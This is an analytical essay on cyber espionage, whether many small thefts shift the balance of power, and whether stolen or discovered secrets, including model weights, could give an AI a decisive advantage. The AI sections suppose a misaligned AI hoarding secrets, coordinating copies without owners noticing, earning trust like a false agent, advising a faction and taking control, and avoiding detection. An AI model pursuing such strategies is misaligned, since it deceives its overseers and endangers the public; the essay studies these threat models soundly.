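### Counting cyber operations

Researchers have made more systematic counts of cyber operations. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber conflict between only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. The conflict was mostly restrained and rarely forced anyone to do anything. *Great-Power Offensive Cyber Campaigns* (2022) examined ten American, Russian and Chinese campaigns and concluded that the three countries' leaders had yet to show much confidence in what such operations could achieve.

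These studies are good evidence against the idea that hacking is a cheap substitute for bombing, but weaker evidence about espionage, because a spy who copies a file isn't trying to force a concession and does best if the victim never notices. The studies of East German industry and of American firms come closest to measuring the value of stolen information, but they measure effects on productivity and revenue, which are several steps removed from the balance of power.

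### Can many small thefts add up?

Some American and European scholars argue that looking for decisive cases is the wrong approach to cyberspace. Harknett and Smeets (2020), in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, ask why states would put so much effort into hacking if it achieved very little. They argue that single operations are parts of campaigns, which can shift relative power without a war.

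The argument starts from the fact that computer networks constantly connect every state to its rivals. These networks have many weaknesses but are resilient, so a state can keep exploiting them without bringing the whole system down. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett call each theft a cyber *fait accompli*, a limited gain that the thief keeps because the victim is unaware of it or is unable or unwilling to respond. No single theft is serious enough to justify a military response, so the thief can continue for years. They wrote the 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory* with Emily Goldman, and in *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, they argue that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran have been eroding American power this way.

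Harknett and Smeets's main example is China, particularly the 2014 theft by Chinese hackers of nearly 22 million records of current and former employees from the US government's personnel office. The records included security forms that listed debts and drug use, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. Other hackers took medical data from the insurer Anthem, travel records from United Airlines and hotel bookings from Marriott. Together, the records could help China work out which Americans are spies, where they have travelled and which of them might be open to blackmail, so the harm could extend beyond the organisations that were hacked. Harknett and Smeets also count the victim's costs, such as Lockheed Martin having to rewrite software for the F-35 after hackers stole data about it.

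Their other favourite case is North Korea, which has robbed banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to get around UN sanctions. A UN panel estimated in 2019 that the thefts had raised up to $2 billion. They are a strong example of small operations adding up to something a state badly needs. But stolen money is useful immediately, whereas a state still has to turn a stolen secret into a weapon or a decision.

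### The reply

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who spent a year at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, sees cyber conflict as a familiar kind of intelligence contest. In *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019), he describes rival services competing over a long period to collect and exploit secrets, undermine each other's morale and alliances, sabotage each other and prepare access for a future war. Such a contest has no clear end, and it is usually impossible to tell who is winning. Even someone who knew everything both sides had stolen would not know how much they had understood or whether their leaders had listened. Rovner judges that China has had "mixed results" in turning stolen information into military strength.

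Chesney, Smeets and colleagues brought the two sides together in *Policy Roundtable*. Jon Lindsay, who shares Rovner's view, argues there that Cyber Command has a strong interest in treating espionage as a new kind of military competition. He compares this with the early US Air Force, whose theory that bombing alone could win wars also helped it become independent. The warning about motives is fair, but it doesn't make the theory wrong. Elsewhere Lindsay has argued that deception doesn't scale well, because the most valuable targets are the hardest to fool and each needs its own preparation. Fischerkeller and Harknett answer that Chinese hackers have targeted hundreds, perhaps thousands, of companies. Warner, by then Cyber Command's historian, agrees with them that operations on this scale differ in kind from traditional spying.

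Part of the dispute is only about terminology. In *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, a review of Lindsay's latest book, Healey (2026) recalls working on the same question at the Pentagon in 1998. Something called an intelligence contest can still have large effects, as the struggle between Bletchley Park and the German codebreakers did.

The more important disagreement is about whether gains from espionage last. Suppose a weaker state has 60% of its rival's strength, and theft adds two percentage points a year. If the gains are permanent, the state reaches 80% in ten years. If a fifth of the accumulated gain becomes obsolete every year because the victim changes its designs and codes, the state reaches only about 69% in ten years and can never get past 70%.

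Both sides can find support in the historical cases:

| Case | Support for cumulative gains | Support for modest effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American submarines against Japan | Hundreds of small successes crippled Japanese shipping | They needed a war, and the United States would very probably have won without the decrypts |
| East German technology theft | Productivity was perhaps 15% higher | The country stayed far behind and collapsed |
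| Chinese technology theft | American victims lost revenue, and Chinese weapons improved greatly | China also bought technology and spent heavily, and nobody has measured what theft added |

The submarine campaign is the clearest case of small gains adding up, partly because each ship sunk was a permanent loss. Gains from stolen computer designs did not accumulate in this way, because IBM's next generation kept making the Soviet bloc's copies obsolete. The East German records also count against the idea that every theft adds a little, because a few stolen items produced most of the benefit, though a service may still have to steal a great deal to find those few.

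The moles and most of the technology theft of the Cold War also support Rovner and Lindsay's view. Moscow ran that campaign for decades, on a huge scale and without provoking a war. This was almost exactly the approach recommended under the theory of cumulative gains, yet Moscow still lost ground. China is a better test because it can use more of what it steals, though Lindsay's doubts about this were more convincing ten years ago than they are now. But China's rise can't settle the argument because too much besides espionage contributed to it.

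## Whether secret information could give an AI a decisive advantage

Whether small thefts add up matters more if the thief could be an AI that reads everything it steals. The usual term for this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

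A decisive advantage is a much higher standard than a decisive secret, which only has to change one outcome. Even the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 probably didn't meet it. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

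Secrets might help create a decisive advantage in two ways. A state could steal AI technology from whoever is ahead, or a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could collect secrets for itself.

### How long a technological lead lasts

Bostrom used six Cold War technology races to estimate how far ahead a leader usually gets. The second country followed the first after about 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Ord took three of these races and listed the dates for the first five nuclear powers. The numbers in brackets are years behind the United States:

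| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 (4) | 1952 (7) | 1960 (15) | 1964 (19) |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 (1) | 1957 (5) | 1968 (16) | 1967 (15) |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 (1) | 1968 (9) | 1985 (26) | 1971 (12) |

The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 got most of its power from fission, and Bostrom counts his 36 months to the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb, in 1955. The missile dates seem to be for when missiles entered service, since the Soviet Union had tested one in 1957. Britain bought its missiles from the United States.

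A country can have the ideas for a weapon long before it has one. Britain had scientists at Los Alamos, yet it tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did.

Judging by the atomic spies, Ord expects that even an AI group as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. The range fits the leaks he lists. Moscow had a summary of the MAUD report two months after the British finished it, and learned of the plutonium route about two years after American scientists had shown that plutonium would work. Ord argues that researchers therefore have to work on safety all along, rather than making AI more powerful first and sorting out its safety just before it reaches strong general intelligence, as some people have suggested. By then, he argues, rivals would be so close behind that the leader would have almost no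 time for safety.

Ord admits that the Soviet success may have depended on having so many communist sympathisers in the right jobs, though he thinks people who believe in open technology could leak secrets too. A weakness in his argument is that the United States kept its nuclear monopoly for four years despite the leaks. A leaked idea helps a rival catch up quickly only if the rival already has the engineers and equipment to use it. Several AI companies do, so Ord's conclusion may fit AI better than it fits the bomb.

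The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast AI improves. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, which would far surpass any person. The project spends the first nine months reaching the "crossover", where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and the last three reaching strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, while its rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could use the time in between to disable the rival for good. If the rival steals enough to cut the lead to two months, it reaches the crossover in month 11 and finishes in month 14. The race is then much closer, though the rival may still be too late.

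So stealing from the leader usually makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely, just as Soviet spying shortened the American monopoly. The thief could gain such an advantage only if it could do more with the technology than its victim could. Bostrom adds that a leader might get so far ahead that rivals could no longer understand and use what they stole, much as China struggled with jet engines.

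### Stealing a finished model

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they make up the trained model. A thief who gets them has a working product without having to do the expensive training, whereas the Soviets still had to make plutonium after they got the drawings of the plutonium bomb.

The American research institute RAND interviewed 32 experts for its paper *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The paper cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two of the leading models at the time. A thief who has a model's weights needs only its architecture, which the weights might reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

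Running a stolen model for one user takes little computing power, but a state that wanted millions of copies working at once would need a great many advanced chips. If the victim has a million chips and the thief has 100,000 similar ones, the thief can run only a tenth as many copies. The stolen model also stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the victim goes on training better ones. The Soviet bloc had the same problem with IBM computers. But a sufficiently capable stolen model could help the thief's researchers build the next one, whereas a stolen computer couldn't design its successor.

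The weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. Even so, RAND notes that a leading model has leaked irretrievably at least once and perhaps twice. The leaks involved a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither seems to have been the work of a foreign intelligence service.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular of a report its chief executive co-wrote, lists 38 distinct ways attackers might get at a model's weights. The report also defines five levels of security. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the third organised criminals and disloyal employees, and the fifth a state that has made the company a top target. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading companies were finishing level two and moving towards level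 three. If that is right, most of them could not reliably keep out a determined state.

The ideas behind a model are harder to guard than its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a valuable technique can be simple enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing the latest techniques would help a company that is two years behind as much as having eight times the computing power.

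Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it, though this has drawbacks, as the Admiralty found at Jutland after keeping Room 40's experts apart from its operations staff. They expect the strictest measures, such as isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel, to change how companies work, and think some would need government help.

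In the best-documented recent theft, Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the systems that connect them while working there as an engineer. An American jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Such documents could help a country build the computing hardware that stolen model weights don't provide, though nobody has shown that they helped China much. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model, but a successful theft might well stay secret.

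### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, developers ask one model many questions and train another on its answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well this works in January 2025, when it trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its large R1 model. One of the smaller models scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 47% for a model of the same size trained by trial and error without R1's answers.

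DeepSeek was copying its own model there, but American companies say Chinese companies have also copied theirs. OpenAI said that same month that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on selling chips to China, so it has reasons to stress the problem.

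Distillation is a borderline kind of espionage, because the company sells the answers and objects only to how the customer uses them. It also yields less than stealing the weights would. The customer still needs a decent model of its own to train, and that model can learn only what the answers contain. As with the stolen aircraft files, outsiders cannot tell how much time distillation saves.

### What an AI could do better than a spy service

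An AI that collected secrets for itself would have to complete the same five steps as a government, from obtaining a secret to acting on it before the victim adapted.

An AI could handle more material than human analysts could. Hinsley's figures imply that the Allies read about 3 million German signals from the end of 1942. If these averaged 200 words, a model could have read them all for about $4,000 at RAND's 2024 price. It could also have translated each one and plotted the U-boats within seconds, but it would still have needed the signals and the day's Enigma settings.

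Better analysis would help most where the clues exist but nobody has put them together. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior security officials, lists a state's ability to understand a changing situation among the main ways AI could affect the balance of power. Before Pearl Harbor, an AI with every American decrypt might have given Hawaii more attention. But it could not have read the Japanese naval messages that nobody had deciphered, and no analyst can discover a decision that the other side hasn't made yet.

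Bostrom thinks an AI would have a further advantage in secrecy, because it could have "perfectly loyal parts". A human organisation may employ people who are greedy or resentful, as the CIA did with Ames. An AI could divide a secret plan among thousands of copies of itself, none of which would betray it. This assumes that all the copies have the same goals and can communicate without their owners noticing. Grace adds that copies of even a very capable AI may work for different people, in which case they would not be a single power.

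### What an AI would still need

Suppose an AI became almost perfect at the first three steps (obtaining, understanding and believing a secret), while a human service had an 80% chance at each of the five:

| | Each of the first three steps | Sufficient means | In time | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human service | 80% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| An AI with an army behind it | 99% | 80% | 80% | 62% |
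| An AI with little physical power | 99% | 5% | 80% | 4% |

These numbers are invented, but the defenders of Crete, who knew the German plan, were in much the same position as the AI in the last row.

World domination would require far more force than holding an island. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will dominate everyone else, because they will have billions of automated scientists and engineers. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have to disable all its rivals' nuclear weapons at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. AI might help the state design ways to find submarines and mobile launchers, aim missiles more accurately and shoot down those fired in reply. But the state would also have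 to build these systems in large numbers, including a huge amount of equipment in space.

Secret information alone could not give an AI a decisive advantage. If a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of locating each one, the attacker has only a 60% chance of locating all ten. It would also need to destroy them within hours, before they moved. How soon it could build the means to do that would depend on materials and factories, as the timing of Stalin's first atomic bomb depended on plutonium.

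An AI without its own forces might try to use human ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, suggested in Grace's discussion that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. He compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men won with the help of local allies.

Secret information would give an AI a decisive advantage only if somebody powerful believed the AI. Stalin dismissed accurate warnings from Churchill because he suspected the motive, and people would have at least as much reason to suspect an AI's. But a government whose AI had given it good advice for years would probably stop checking. That would be a mistake, since a false agent also begins by handing over real secrets to win trust.

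The AI would also have to stay undetected for a long time. Many small thefts may add up to a large advantage, but each one adds to the risk of discovery. If each secret operation carries a 1% risk, the chance that 200 of them all go unnoticed is only 13%. And if copies of the AI all behave alike, an investigator who catches one may learn how to find the rest. Discovery would not necessarily stop the AI, though. The US Navy saw signs of a leak for years while Walker went on selling its encryption keys.

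Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the main case against Bostrom in the same discussion. He argued that a small group with a better technology usually makes slower progress than the rest of the world combined, so the technology spreads before the group can dominate. By his estimate, a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that an AI could steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano replied that it would then have to be better at theft than the rest of the world, and that governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company was to seize theirs.

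He did accept that a very sudden jump in ability could give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, particularly over a world that was unprepared. He expected the world to have prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible, which now seems optimistic, given the guesses about security at AI companies. But an AI that suddenly became 10,000 times as productive would owe its power mostly to that jump, and stolen secrets would add fairly little. Secrets would matter more to a weaker AI, which would also find it harder to act on them. (Such an AI could still do enormous harm without dominating anything.)

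### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

AI has now found the kind of secrets that intelligence services have always wanted. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are also meant to withstand quantum computers.

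The companies told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Defenders began to respond before the companies' announcement. On 2 December the NSA (2026), America's signals intelligence agency, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected the first reactions, including a call from eight large technology companies for everyone to switch "as soon as possible". The head of one of them, Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of encryption, was affected. That advice may be broader than the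 findings, since the Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard form of RSA.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was calmer. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, a report for The Record, Martin (2026) quotes the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid but posed "no immediate threat". He did not expect criminals to be able to use it. The centre kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, which Whitehouse stressed was not optional. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts interviewed by Geller (2026) also advised businesses to switch quickly without panicking. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

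A hostile state that had found the weaknesses first would have kept them secret, and a misaligned AI might have done the same. Either would still have needed the messages. An intelligence service that taps cables may already have many, but an AI running in a data centre would have to obtain them. Whitehouse also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

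Anyone who found the weaknesses and kept quiet also could not have counted on being the only one who knew for long. Bostrom mentions that British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, in the early 1970s. Academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978. This time two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, though not necessarily the same ones. But if everyone who found the weaknesses had kept quiet, some important systems might have stayed exposed until 2030, a longer period than the Allies spent reading the U-boats' messages.

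Switching to new cryptography also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Much of it will be useless by then, but a list of agents or a weapon design could still be valuable after ten years.
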